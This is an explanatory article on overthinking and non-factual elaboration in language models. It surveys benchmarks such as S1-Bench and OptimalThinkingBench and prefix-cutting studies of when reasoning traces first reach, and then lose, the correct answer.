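# Overthinking and non-factual elaboration in language models on short, simple inputs

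## What overthinking and non-factual elaboration mean

Language models are programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Many write far more than a simple question needs. Researchers call this *overthinking* when the excess is in the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Extra text in the answer itself is *non-factual elaboration* if it is false or unsupported.

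Take the question "If a steel rod is 1 metre long, what is its length in centimetres?", which comes from a set of test questions by Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*. The three replies below are invented illustrations. One is a single line:

> 100 centimetres.

Another reaches the same answer by a long route:

> The rod is 1 metre long, and I need its length in centimetres. The prefix "centi" means one hundredth, so 1 metre is 100 centimetres. Let me check that. A metre is 10 decimetres and a decimetre is 10 centimetres, and 10 times 10 is 100. Does it matter that the rod is steel? No, the material does not change the unit. I could also go through millimetres. A metre is 1,000 millimetres, and 1,000 divided by 10 is 100. A school ruler is 30 centimetres, so a bit more than three rulers should make a metre, which fits. The answer is 100 centimetres.

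The last is short, but it adds something nobody asked for:

> 100 centimetres. The metre began as the length of a steel bar in London.

Everything in the long reply is true. The sentence about London is false because France defined the metre in the 1790s from the size of the Earth and made the standard bar of platinum.

Real replies can be much longer than the invented one. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) prints part of a 619-token response to "What is the answer of 1 plus 2?" from DeepSeek R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In that excerpt, the model counts apples, then fingers, then steps along a number line.

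### How a model writes a reply

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word, and researchers usually give lengths in tokens. A model writes one token at a time. At each step it takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end, and the model computes again. Writing out intermediate steps can therefore help, because each result becomes input for the next step. A false statement also becomes input, and the model cannot delete it, only write a correction later in the text.

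A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out reasoning before it answers. This text is called the reasoning trace, whether or not the user sees it. Reasoning models differ from chat models in their training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found no obvious difference in structure between the two, apart from a few experimental designs. Some models can run with the trace on (thinking mode) or off (non-thinking mode), which lets researchers compare the same model in both modes.

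*Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model's output as reasoning steps and a final answer. Either part can be too long even when the other is not. A 600-token trace takes time and costs money even if the user reads only "100 centimetres", and a model with no trace can still produce the sentence about London.

### Four things that studies measure

Claims about "long answers" or "wrong answers" often conflate four properties: the length of the text, whether the final answer is correct, whether the intermediate statements in the trace are true, and whether any explanation added to the answer is true.

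Studies differ even in how they measure length, so a reported reduction of one half can refer to different quantities. On their simple questions, Aggarwal and colleagues counted only the tokens in the reasoning trace, so a model in non-thinking mode has a measured length of zero however much it writes to the user. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, counted the whole response. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, mainly counted steps, which they separated at line breaks.

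Final-answer correctness is the easiest measure to score and to overinterpret. Zhang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, grade the final answers on their benchmark, S1-Bench (a fixed set of test questions). They told GPT-4o to accept any answer that contains the right one, and to treat some extra detail and expanded discussion as appropriate. Its grades agreed well with those of three human annotators. Under this rule, however, the reply about the London bar would probably pass. Even 99 per cent accuracy on such a test does not show whether the added sentences are true.

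A model can reach a right answer through false intermediate statements, or a wrong answer through true ones. Zhang and colleagues sorted replies by whether the final answer was right and by what the trace contained, and among the smaller models they often found right answers after traces with errors. When asked to output the number 7 four times without separators, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs correctly reasoned that 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 equals 28 but never produced 7777. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a weak causal link between valid traces and correct answers in controlled synthetic tasks, where models could reach right answers through invalid or even irrelevant reasoning.

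Researchers usually measure the truth of the added explanation by splitting the text into separate factual statements and checking each against evidence. The share of statements that the evidence supports is the text's factual precision. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Wang and colleagues point out that hallucinations can occur in the trace as well as in the answer.

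Scored on all four quantities, the invented replies look like this:

| Reply | Length | Final answer | Statements in the trace | Added explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | a few tokens | right | no trace | none |
| Long reasoning | about 135 tokens | right | all true | none |
| London bar | about 20 tokens | right | no trace | false |

Scoring only final answers could not distinguish the replies, and scoring only length would identify the wrong one as the problem.

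### Verbose and harmful overthinking, and non-factual elaboration

Many writers define overthinking by its length, cost and harm to performance together. Yue and colleagues describe unnecessarily long or redundant reasoning that can slow a response, raise its cost and even lower its accuracy, and Hu and colleagues also link redundancy to falling performance. These joint definitions are a problem because a method that reduces cost may not reduce errors. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) instead starts from a definition based on length alone.

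Caldarella and colleagues distinguish two kinds of overthinking. *Verbose overthinking* is reasoning that continues after the right answer is available and leaves that answer unchanged. The long reply about the rod is an example, since it gives the answer at the end of its second sentence and about three quarters of its words come afterwards. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) gives an algebra example. The problem is to find the sum of the squares of two positive numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The trace has the answer, 58, by its fourth step. It then works out that the numbers are 3 and 7 and confirms that 9 + 49 is 58, but removing these redundant steps doesn't change the answer.

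*Harmful overthinking* is reasoning that continues after the right answer is available and ends in a wrong one. The invented trace would be an example if it continued, "But steel expands when it is warm, so the rod is really 101 centimetres."

Both definitions depend on the word "available", and researchers have tested for availability in two ways. Some look for the place where the trace first states the right answer. Caldarella and colleagues instead cut the trace at each step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the first cut that gave the right answer. The second method can find an answer that the model never wrote down, but it can also count a lucky guess as an available answer.

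Non-factual elaboration is false or unsupported material that goes beyond what the question needs. It can occur without a reasoning trace, and it can accompany a correct answer. True elaboration does not count. What a question needs is partly a matter of judgement. For example, the history of the metre is unnecessary in a unit conversion but necessary if the user asked where the metre came from.

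### Three tests of "simple"

A simple question is one that the model, or a much smaller model, can answer reliably with little or no written reasoning. Studies have tested for simplicity in three ways, and a question can pass one test and fail another.

The oldest test is whether people find the question easy. *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) introduced GSM8K-Zero, a set of questions that need no calculation. Models of that time, including Llama-2 and Claude-2, tended to calculate at length anyway.

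A stricter test of whether a question is simple is whether small models answer it reliably. To build S1-Bench, Zhang and colleagues took questions that human annotators had judged easy and gave them to four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model answered each question thirty times, at three settings of randomness, and the researchers kept a question only if every answer was right. One of their sample questions is "How many centimeters equal 1 meter?"

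The third test measures how much written reasoning a model needs before it can give the right answer. Caldarella and colleagues define difficulty this way, and they found that models often needed none.

How easy a question is for people is a poor guide to how easy it is for a model. Zhang and colleagues also ran their four small models on older benchmarks. The models averaged 87 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that require calculation, but only 78 per cent on GSM8K-Zero, which requires none. On RoR-Bench, a set of elementary-school reasoning problems, they averaged 14 per cent. A model may therefore produce a long trace on a question people find easy because the question is hard for the model.

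Models can also solve some hard problems with little or no written reasoning. Caldarella and colleagues found that Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, got 25 per cent right with no written reasoning on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and 37 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Neither figure is strong evidence alone, since AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and GPQA is multiple-choice with four options, so guessing yields about 25 per cent. But the same pattern appeared on larger sets of questions about images and diagrams, where most of the problems that the models could solve took little or no written reasoning.

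Whether a question is simple also depends on the model. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) sorted the same 7,473 GSM8K questions by difficulty for two reasoning models, counting a question as easy if every sampled answer was right. By that test, 4,809 questions were easy for one model and 2,118 for the other. The claim that "models overthink easy questions" is therefore incomplete without the model and the test used to define "easy".

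A question can be short without having a short expected answer, and vice versa. The steel rod question is short and has a short answer. Some studies instead give a model a long document and expect a three-word answer, which the model may have to search for. "Explain how vaccines work" is only four words but calls for several paragraphs. A short question with a short answer can also have many right answers. Asked for a three-letter English animal word, Hunyuan-T1, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Tencent, had "cat" and "dog" at the start of its trace, then went on through ant, ape, bat, fox, rat and cow while reasoning about which one the user would prefer.

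### Four readings of the extra text

Researchers have read the surplus in four ways, and each has some evidence behind it.

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, the first large study of overthinking, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) argued that overthinking is wasteful. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, produced 13 solutions to "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" Across three sets of mathematics problems, when QwQ or DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer, its first solution already contained that answer more than 92 per cent of the time.

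**Overthinking causes errors.** Harmful overthinking is the direct evidence for this. The errors may arise because models write token by token, so one bad sentence in a needless check becomes input for everything after it.

Overthinking can be read as a symptom of uncertainty, meaning that the model writes more because it is already unsure. Yue and colleagues describe models that fall into loops of repeated checking when they have low confidence in their intermediate results. *BARREL* (2025) reports that wrong responses were 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as right ones in the models it started from. That ratio doesn't show whether overthinking is a symptom of uncertainty or a cause of error, because a hard question can lead to both a long response and a wrong answer without either causing the other.

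Thinking improved some models' accuracy on simple questions in tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, although they concluded that thinking models often spend hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without improving performance. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, scored 97.4 per cent on the simple questions in non-thinking mode and 99.3 per cent in thinking mode, a drop from 26 errors per thousand to 7. It used an average of 706 tokens of reasoning. The smallest Qwen3 model in the main results improved from 89.0 to 93.8 per cent. Whether such gains justify the extra tokens depends on how serious a mistake would be for the user.

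Researchers can partly distinguish these readings by removing the extra text while keeping the model and the question the same. Accuracy rises if the text caused errors, falls if it helped, and stays the same if it was waste or only a symptom. Telling waste from a symptom requires also checking whether the model writes more on the questions it gets wrong. Average accuracy can still mislead, because the same habit of checking may correct one answer and spoil another, leaving the average unchanged.

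## Benchmarks of elementary questions

One of the earliest tests for unnecessary calculation is GSM8K-Zero, which Chiang and Lee released in January 2024, before companies began selling reasoning models. They took word problems from GSM8K, removed the final sentence of each, which asks for an unknown quantity, and used ChatGPT to write a replacement question about a number already given in the problem. In one problem, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small pizzas with 8 slices each, and the question is how many slices a large pizza has. Llama-2-70b, a chat model from Meta, calculated that Albert could eat 48 slices and never gave the correct answer, 16.

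Chiang and Lee kept a question only if GPT-4 gave the expected number, which left 2,978 of the 3,500 questions. They counted a reply as redundant if it contained a mathematical sign such as × or =. By that rule, 12 per cent of GPT-4's replies were redundant, compared with 47 per cent for ChatGPT, 75 per cent for Claude-2 and 80 to 89 per cent for three sizes of Llama-2.

Replies with calculations were also wrong more often. Llama-2-70b was right 88 per cent of the time when it did not calculate and 46 per cent when it did, while ChatGPT was right 97 and 61 per cent of the time, respectively. The calculations may not have caused the errors, because a muddled question could lead a model both to calculate and to answer wrongly. Chiang and Lee checked 250 questions by hand and estimated that about 15 per cent of the set was invalid. Results from PaLM, a Google model, are weak evidence that the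 calculations did matter in the other models. PaLM was right 41 per cent of the time with or without calculations, and it often wrote them after its answer, when they could no longer change it.

### Counting repeated solutions

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues studied the first reasoning models, counting solutions instead of mathematical signs. They defined a solution as a part of the response that states an answer. QwQ-32B-Preview's response to the question about 2 plus 3 was 901 tokens long and contained 13 solutions, all giving the answer 5. The first took 39 tokens. In later ones, the model counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals.

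They proposed two measures. *Outcome efficiency* is the share of the response that the model had written when it first reached the right answer, here 39 out of 901 tokens, or 4.3 per cent. Over a whole test set it is the average of

σ × (tokens up to the first right answer ÷ all tokens),

where σ is 1 if any solution in the response is right and 0 if none is. *Process efficiency* is the share of tokens in solutions that try something new. GPT-4o sorted the 13 solutions into seven strategies. The first solution under each strategy counts as new, and those seven add up to 323 tokens, or about 36 per cent.

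The 2 plus 3 response is an extreme case. On ASDIV, a set of elementary-school word problems, QwQ averaged 3.5 solutions, 742 tokens and an outcome efficiency of 42 per cent. DeepSeek R1, which appears in a revised version of the study, averaged 4.5 solutions, 845 tokens and 46 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 166 tokens and got 95.6 per cent of the problems right, compared with 96.9 per cent for QwQ and 97.1 per cent for R1. Both reasoning models repeated themselves more on these problems than on harder competition problems, where they wrote more tokens but fewer solutions.

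Outcome efficiency has two limitations. Because σ is 1 if *any* solution is right, a response that reaches 5 and then settles on 6 gets the same credit as one that stays with 5. The measure therefore detects verbose overthinking but not harmful overthinking. It also treats everything before the first answer as useful, so a model that rambled for 800 tokens and then answered once would score 100 per cent.

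### S1-Bench: length

These two studies covered only mathematics. S1-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, has 422 questions, 220 in English and 202 in Chinese, with an average length of 14 tokens. They fall into four groups: simple reasoning, common knowledge, following an instruction ("Output a four-digit number") and analysis, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. When a question failed the thirty-answer test with the four small models, the researchers had a model simplify it and tested it again, up to three times.

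They then gave the questions to 28 reasoning models from 2025 or slightly earlier, with between 1.5 and 671 billion parameters, and sampled five responses to each question. The responses averaged 578 tokens, 13.8 times the small models' average of 42. OpenAI's o4-mini had the shortest average, at 130 tokens, and Light-R1-32B, from the Chinese company Qihoo 360, had the longest, at 1,095. These averages leave out responses that never stopped, so they may be too low.

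The ratio of 13.8 compares reasoning models with different models, so it reflects other differences between them as well as the effect of thinking. The same paper contains a fairer comparison between two modes of the same model. Qwen3-32B wrote 669 tokens per response in thinking mode and 103 in non-thinking mode, a ratio of 6.5, which is about half of 13.8. The ratios for three smaller Qwen3 models were between 5 and 7.5.

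The ratio was even larger on the English instruction-following questions, where the reasoning models wrote 82 times as much as the small ones, mostly because the small models needed only 8 tokens. The reasoning models wrote 673, about the same as on English knowledge questions (665). However, the three versions of s1.1, a family of research models trained on only a thousand examples, averaged around 2,000. Zhang and colleagues found that responses were longest when a question had many correct answers that were easy to check, such as four-digit numbers. The models found one quickly and then went on to other candidates.

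The models took about equally long to reach their first solution, but the long-winded ones then solved the question again more times. Size made little difference to length. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 235 billion parameters averaged 596 and 702 tokens, while the models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs all averaged between 430 and 490. Because length varied with model family rather than size, Zhang and colleagues suspect that it depends on training methods and data.

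### S1-Bench: accuracy

Most of the larger models scored above 99 per cent, and DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 got every response right. Their extra text was wasted, at least as far as the final answer goes. Three small models scored below 90 per cent: s1.1-7B with 88.6, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model with 81.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron-8B with 79.8. When all five responses to a question had to be right, the last two fell to 54.5 and 59.0 per cent respectively.

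Much of the small models' shortfall in these figures comes from responses that lacked a required marker or never ended, rather than from wrong answers. A response counted only if the marker separated the trace from a final answer. Only 89.0 per cent of s1.1-7B's responses had the right format, which explains nearly all of its failures. For Nemotron-8B the figure was 84.3 per cent, which accounts for about three quarters of its shortfall. Only the DeepSeek model failed mostly by giving wrong answers. A reply that never ends is also useless, but it needs a different remedy from a wrong answer.

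Nvidia built Nemotron-8B on Llama-3.1-8B, and the makers of s1.1-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B. Both original models were among the four small models used to screen the S1-Bench questions, so the later training did introduce failures on questions that the original models could handle. However, the researchers kept only questions that the original models always answered correctly, so the retrained versions could not score higher. S1-Bench can therefore show that reasoning does harm on simple questions, but has almost no room to show that it helps.

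The three models' average scores were lowest on knowledge questions (76.7 per cent) and instructions (78.6 per cent), compared with 86.5 per cent on analysis and 88.1 per cent on reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning may have made the models lose factual knowledge. That is possible, but the averages cover only three models and include format failures. The DeepSeek model also started from a version of Qwen that specialised in mathematics, which may have lacked that knowledge already.

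### Calling a question easy and writing at length anyway

Many of the responses open with a remark about the question, such as calling it straightforward. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort these openings by whether they called the question easy, difficult or something in between. In 18 of 23 models, responses that opened by calling the question easy were longer than the model's overall average, although they should be shorter if such remarks guided response length.

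Zhang and colleagues propose that the models may doubt their own first judgement. In the three models they examined, they also found that probabilities were more evenly spread over the possible next tokens in responses that called the question easy, which is consistent with more exploration. But these remarks were most common on the reasoning questions, which drew the longest responses of the four groups anyway, so the type of question may explain some of the difference in length. Still, in nearly every model, responses that called a question easy were not noticeably shorter than the others.

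The remark could be a stock phrase that means nothing, so the researchers also examined the internal values that two of the DeepSeek models had computed by the end of the question, before writing anything. They trained a small classifier on these values to tell S1-Bench questions from AIME competition problems, then tried it on MATH500, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier labelled 28 per cent of the easiest problems as difficult and 91 per cent of the hardest, with a steady rise in between. Information that tracks difficulty is thus present before the trace begins. The classifier may partly respond to surface features such as length or notation, but even those would be enough for a model to adjust how much it writes.

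### OptimalThinkingBench

Aggarwal and colleagues wanted a benchmark that researchers could renew as models improve, so they had Llama-4-Maverick, a non-thinking model from Meta, write questions and answers in 72 domains, including mechanics, musicology and veterinary medicine. For each domain, it wrote up to five questions for each of four answer types: a number, a choice from a list, a word or short phrase, and a paragraph. The same model then answered every question eight times and judged whether each attempt matched the original answer. The researchers kept the 1,327 questions for which all eight attempts matched, and added 133 problems from the two easiest levels of a competition mathematics set.

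These 1,460 questions are one half of the benchmark, and the other half is hard reasoning tasks. The overall score combines the two so that a model cannot do well just by never thinking.

The measure for the easy half is *overthinking-adjusted accuracy*, the share of questions that the model answers correctly with fewer than t tokens of thinking. To avoid choosing one limit t, the researchers plot this share for every limit from 0 to 1,000 tokens and take the area under the curve, scaled so that the maximum is 100 per cent.

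A correct answer that took k thinking tokens counts at every limit above k, so the area for that question is 1 − k/1000. Wrong answers and those that took more than 1,000 tokens score zero. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly, one without thinking, one after 135 tokens and one after 1,200. The scores are 1, 0.865 and 0. Its accuracy is 100 per cent, but its area score, the average of the three as a percentage, is 62.

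The models below date from 2025. GPT-OSS-120B and o3 are both reasoning models from OpenAI, and anyone can download the first.

| Model | Mode | Accuracy (%) | Average thinking tokens | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | thinking | 97.1 | 154 | 83.3 |
| o3 | thinking | 97.5 | 235 | 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | thinking | 99.3 | 706 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | thinking | 98.3 | 1,632 | 14.6 |
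| Qwen3-235B | non-thinking | 96.9 | 0 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | thinking | 98.1 | 1,588 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | non-thinking | 95.9 | 0 | 95.8 |

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B in thinking mode are about a point apart in accuracy, but Qwen3-235B wrote ten times as much. This is good evidence that reasoning models can answer simple questions accurately without long traces. Thinking did reduce Qwen3-235B's errors from 31 per thousand to 17, so the extra text had some benefit. The benefit was smaller on the general questions alone. Thinking raised accuracy on these by 3.7 points for the smallest Qwen3 model and by less than one point for three of the four larger ones, and it lowered accuracy by a fraction of a point for the fourth.

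The area score implicitly weighs errors against thinking tokens. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, using ten more on every question lowers the score as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B, which does no thinking and got 15 per cent of the questions wrong, scores 85.1, ahead of GPT-OSS-120B, which got 3 per cent wrong. Few users would agree with that ranking for questions about medicine doses.

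Averages can also mislead about the typical reply. If every Sonnet 4 trace had been the average length of 706 tokens, the model's area score would have been about 29. It was 71, so most of its traces must have been short, with a minority of very long ones raising the average. Qwen3's scores were low, so its typical trace must have been near or above the cap.

The 133 easy mathematics problems probably carry half the weight in the published overall average, more than their share of the questions. Qwen3-8B averaged 854 thinking tokens on the general questions and 1,588 overall. If every question counted equally, the mathematics traces would have to average almost 9,000 tokens to produce that gap. The general-question average is the better guide for everyday questions.

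### What makes the traces longer

Aggarwal and colleagues then added options unrelated to the subject to the multiple-choice questions. Each added option lengthened the trace by about 42 tokens, averaged over five Qwen3 models, and the increase was nearly linear. Going from 4 options to 12 would therefore add about 340 tokens without making the question meaningfully harder.

Models also wrote more when the answer was a number, even if the question only asked for a fact, and more on engineering questions than on history questions. In four of the five models compared, thinking did not improve accuracy on the numeric questions by a statistically significant amount. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics has taught models to treat any number as a sign that they need to calculate.

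They conclude that models may rely on superficial cues instead of task complexity. The evidence for superficial cues is strong, but dismissing complexity goes too far, because a set of only easy questions cannot show how models respond to difficulty. On the hard half of the same benchmark, Qwen3-8B's output rose to nearly 14,000 tokens. Models do write more when a problem is harder, but they also write a lot on easy questions, and irrelevant features of the question can make them write even more.

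### DUMB500, LLMThinkBench and newer models

*THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) introduced DUMB500, a set of 500 human-written questions, together with a method for cutting reasoning short. The questions cover basic mathematics, casual conversation, simple programming and small writing tasks, and the researchers tested them on open models such as QwQ-32B and the smaller R1 models. Models that wrote more were no more accurate on the mathematics and scored worse on the other three groups. For conversation and writing, the lower scores are partly a result of the grading, because GPT-4o was told to mark conciseness among other criteria, so a long reply loses points even if everything in it is correct.

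LLMThinkBench generates fresh arithmetic problems of 14 kinds, including sorting, division and finding a median. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, ran 53 models on it and reported that reasoning models write about 18 times as many tokens and are sometimes less accurate. That figure matches one pair of Microsoft models, in which Phi-4 got 78.9 per cent right with 379 tokens and Phi-4-reasoning-plus got 69.5 per cent with 6,781. In a smaller pair, the reasoning model was more accurate. Phi-4-mini-reasoning wrote eleven times as much as Phi-4-mini and got 70.2 per cent right, compared with 54.6. Many of the problems are not elementary, since some involve lists of 64 numbers, where written steps are a sensible way to keep track. The benchmark's Overthinking Score combines accuracy with brevity, and higher is better despite the name. Brevity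 is measured relative to the models with the shortest and longest responses in the comparison, so adding a new model can change the scores of all the others.

The gap between the two modes persists in models of 2026. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports accuracy and response time on 200 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions with multiple-choice answers:

| Model | Accuracy, non-thinking (%) | Accuracy, thinking (%) | Response time, thinking ÷ non-thinking |
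|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.0 | 96.5 | 18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.0 | 99.5 | 26 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 98.0 | 99.0 | 15 |

The gain for DeepSeek V4-Flash is two questions out of 200. The two larger models ran at high effort settings (effort settings control how much a model reasons), so the gap might be smaller at a lower setting. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna got all 200 right without thinking. The smallest model gained the most, as the smallest Qwen3 had on the general questions of 2025. Time is only a rough measure of length because it also depends on the hardware. ARC-Easy has been public since 2018, so its questions may have been in the models' training data.

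Differences between model families remain large, at least on harder problems. On *OckBench* (2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 76 per cent of the problems using about 3,300 tokens per problem, while the largest Qwen3.5 model solved 67.5 per cent using about 26,000.

### How far to trust the counts

Zhang and colleagues counted the tokens of every response with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), which requires the full text. OpenAI does not give users the full reasoning of o3 or o4-mini, so the figure of 130 tokens for o4-mini probably leaves out much of its reasoning. This makes the finding that commercial models use fewer tokens than open ones less certain. GPT-OSS-120B is better evidence that a reasoning model can be brief, since its full reasoning can be inspected.

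Tokenizers are a smaller problem. Two tokenizers can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and Srivastava and colleagues used each model's own where they could. This hardly matters for a sixteenfold difference, but it could reverse the ranking of two models with similar token counts. Price comparisons can also mislead. As Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* points out, cost comparisons usually use the price per million tokens. This leaves out how many tokens a model needs, so a model with a lower price per token may cost more overall if it writes ten times as much.

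Questions written by a model can introduce errors into a benchmark. Aggarwal and colleagues required eight matching answers from the model that had written the question, which tested whether the model was consistent. A model that holds a mistaken belief will repeat the mistake eight times and then mark it as correct. One of the surviving questions asks which layer of the atmosphere protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation, and the expected answer is the ozone layer. One model reached that answer early, went back and forth at length and settled on the stratosphere, which contains the ozone layer. The judge marked it wrong. The researchers present this as a case of overthinking, but it is at least as much a case of an ambiguous question. Accuracies range from 97 to 99 per cent, so a few such questions could account for much of the difference between two models.

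OptimalThinkingBench's most serious weakness is its treatment of non-thinking models. It measures only the thinking trace, so a non-thinking model receives full marks for a correct answer whether it writes one line or two pages. Such models often write at length. On the hard half of the benchmark, where the researchers counted all output, Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode averaged 2,223 tokens, which means it was working through the problems in its visible answer. On S1-Bench, which avoids this mistake, Qwen3-32B in non-thinking mode wrote more than twice as much as the small models. A developer could raise a model's area score on OptimalThinkingBench by moving its reasoning from the trace into the answer, where the user would have to read it.

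## What happens after a model has reached the right answer

On S1-Bench, the long traces of most of the larger models almost always ended in a right answer. But a final score doesn't show when a model first reached the answer, or whether continuing could have led it to change that answer. To find out, researchers cut traces short and make the model answer from the part that remains.

### The prefix method

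A prefix is the part of a trace from its beginning up to some cut. Caldarella and colleagues, who published their study in June 2026, used prefixes as follows:

1. The model answers a question normally, and the researchers save the full trace.
2. They split the trace into steps at its line breaks.
3. They give the model the question again with no steps, then with the first step, then with the first two, and so on.
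4. Each time, they add the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of an answer box, so that the model has to fill in an answer at once.
5. A small separate model extracts that answer, and the researchers compare it with the correct one.

The earliest cut that gives the right answer is the *first correct point*. For a trace of N steps, let z(i) be 1 if the answer after i steps is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first correct point, τ, is then the smallest i for which z(i) = 1. The two kinds of overthinking have these formal definitions:

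- Verbose overthinking: τ comes before the last step, and z(N) = 1.
- Harmful overthinking: τ exists, and z(N) = 0.

The harmful rate of a test is the share of its questions on which the model's trace is harmful in this sense.

Here is an invented example. Mia buys four packs of 6 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many does she have left?

| Steps kept | Last step kept | Answer at this cut | z |
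|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | Four packs of 6 make 24 pencils. | 19 | 1 |
| 2 | She gives away 5, and 24 − 5 = 19. | 19 | 1 |
| 3 | Wait, maybe she gives away 5 from each pack. | 19 | 1 |
| 4 | That leaves 1 in each pack, so 4 pencils. | 4 | 0 |

The first correct point is step 1, although 19 doesn't appear in the trace until step 2, because the model can do the subtraction without writing it out. The trace ends in a wrong answer, so this is harmful overthinking. If the model had rejected the odd reading in a fifth step and gone back to 19, it would have been verbose overthinking. The definitions depend only on the first correct point and the final answer, so a trace still counts as verbose if the model loses the right answer and then recovers it.

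### Harmful rates on images and hard questions

The main tests used five models that accept both images and text, on six benchmarks of questions about pictures, diagrams and geometry. Every model had its lowest harmful rate, between 3.9 and 7.8 per cent, on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams. The model R1-VL had a rate of 23.3 per cent on MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with figures. When Caldarella and colleagues pooled the benchmarks by answer format, 24 per cent of the free-form questions that a model got right at some cut ended with a wrong answer, compared with 11 per cent of the multiple-choice ones.

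A separate model classified the errors in 4,842 harmful traces. Calculation errors were never the most common type for any pairing of model and benchmark. Most failures were misreadings of the image or faulty logic. In one trace, the model correctly counted six missing bricks, then misread one side of the picture and changed its answer to five. In another, it correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although it explained that herring would increase. These proportions don't carry over to text-only questions, which have no image to misread.

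The researchers tested two models on text alone, using only hard questions. On GPQA, the harmful rates were 22.1 per cent for Qwen3 and 20.3 per cent for InternS1, an open model designed for science. On AIME 2025, both models had a rate of 33.3 per cent. None of the tests used simple text questions, so the study shows that harmful overthinking exists but not how often it occurs on questions like the one about the steel rod.

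### How much of the rate is luck

Caldarella and colleagues report that stopping at the first correct point would raise accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average. This gain equals the harmful rate by construction, because every question that ends right also has a first correct point. On GPQA, for example, Qwen3's accuracy would rise from 55.8 to 77.9 per cent, a gain of 22.1 points.

Nobody could use this stopping rule in practice, as the researchers acknowledge, because finding the first correct point requires knowing the correct answer. The rule also gives the model many attempts and counts it as right if any of them is correct. A model that guessed at random among four options, independently at each cut, would have a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of being right at least once in ten cuts. Real answers at neighbouring cuts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.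 But Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 125 steps, which gives an undecided model many chances to land on the right option.

The researchers reply that if lucky guesses explained the results, harmful rates should be at least as high on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easy, as on free-form questions, but they were less than half as high.

This reply is partly convincing, since a model is unlikely to guess an angle of 65 degrees. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer format, because the free-form questions are different questions. If they are harder and lead to longer traces, the model has more cuts at which it could be right once. Some free-form answers, such as a count of bricks, are also small whole numbers with few plausible values. Guessing can even lower the harmful rate on multiple-choice questions, because a lucky guess at the last step turns a harmful trace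 into a verbose one.

A robustness check gives the researchers better support by showing that early right answers are not pure noise. They repeated the procedure for one model on MathVision with different random seeds, and ranking the questions by how early the model first answered correctly gave much the same order. But the method takes only one answer at each cut, and one right answer doesn't show whether the model would be right every time or only a third of the time.

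### Sampling sixteen answers at each cut

Guan, Li and colleagues reduced this problem in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026) by repeating the question. They used six open models from 2025: GPT-OSS-20B, two Qwen3 models and three models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They collected 16 traces per question from each model, cut each trace about every 256 tokens, and generated 16 answers at each cut.

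Both measures use the earliest cut in each trace with the highest share of right answers. *Redundancy* is the share of thinking tokens that come after that cut. *Accuracy loss* is the share of right answers at that cut minus the share at the end of the trace. Suppose a trace of 2,000 thinking tokens first reaches its highest share of right answers, 15 of 16, after 500 tokens and ends with 14 of 16. Its redundancy is 75 per cent, and its accuracy loss is one sixteenth, or 6.25 percentage points.

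The table gives averages over the six models. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and the AIME group combines the 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, no thinking (%) | Accuracy, full thinking (%) | Thinking tokens | Redundancy (%) | Accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.1 | 94.6 | 3,678 | 78.8 | 1.83 |
| AIME | 13.1 | 67.2 | 13,121 | 57.2 | 4.88 |
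| GPQA | 37.0 | 63.2 | 5,668 | 61.4 | 16.98 |
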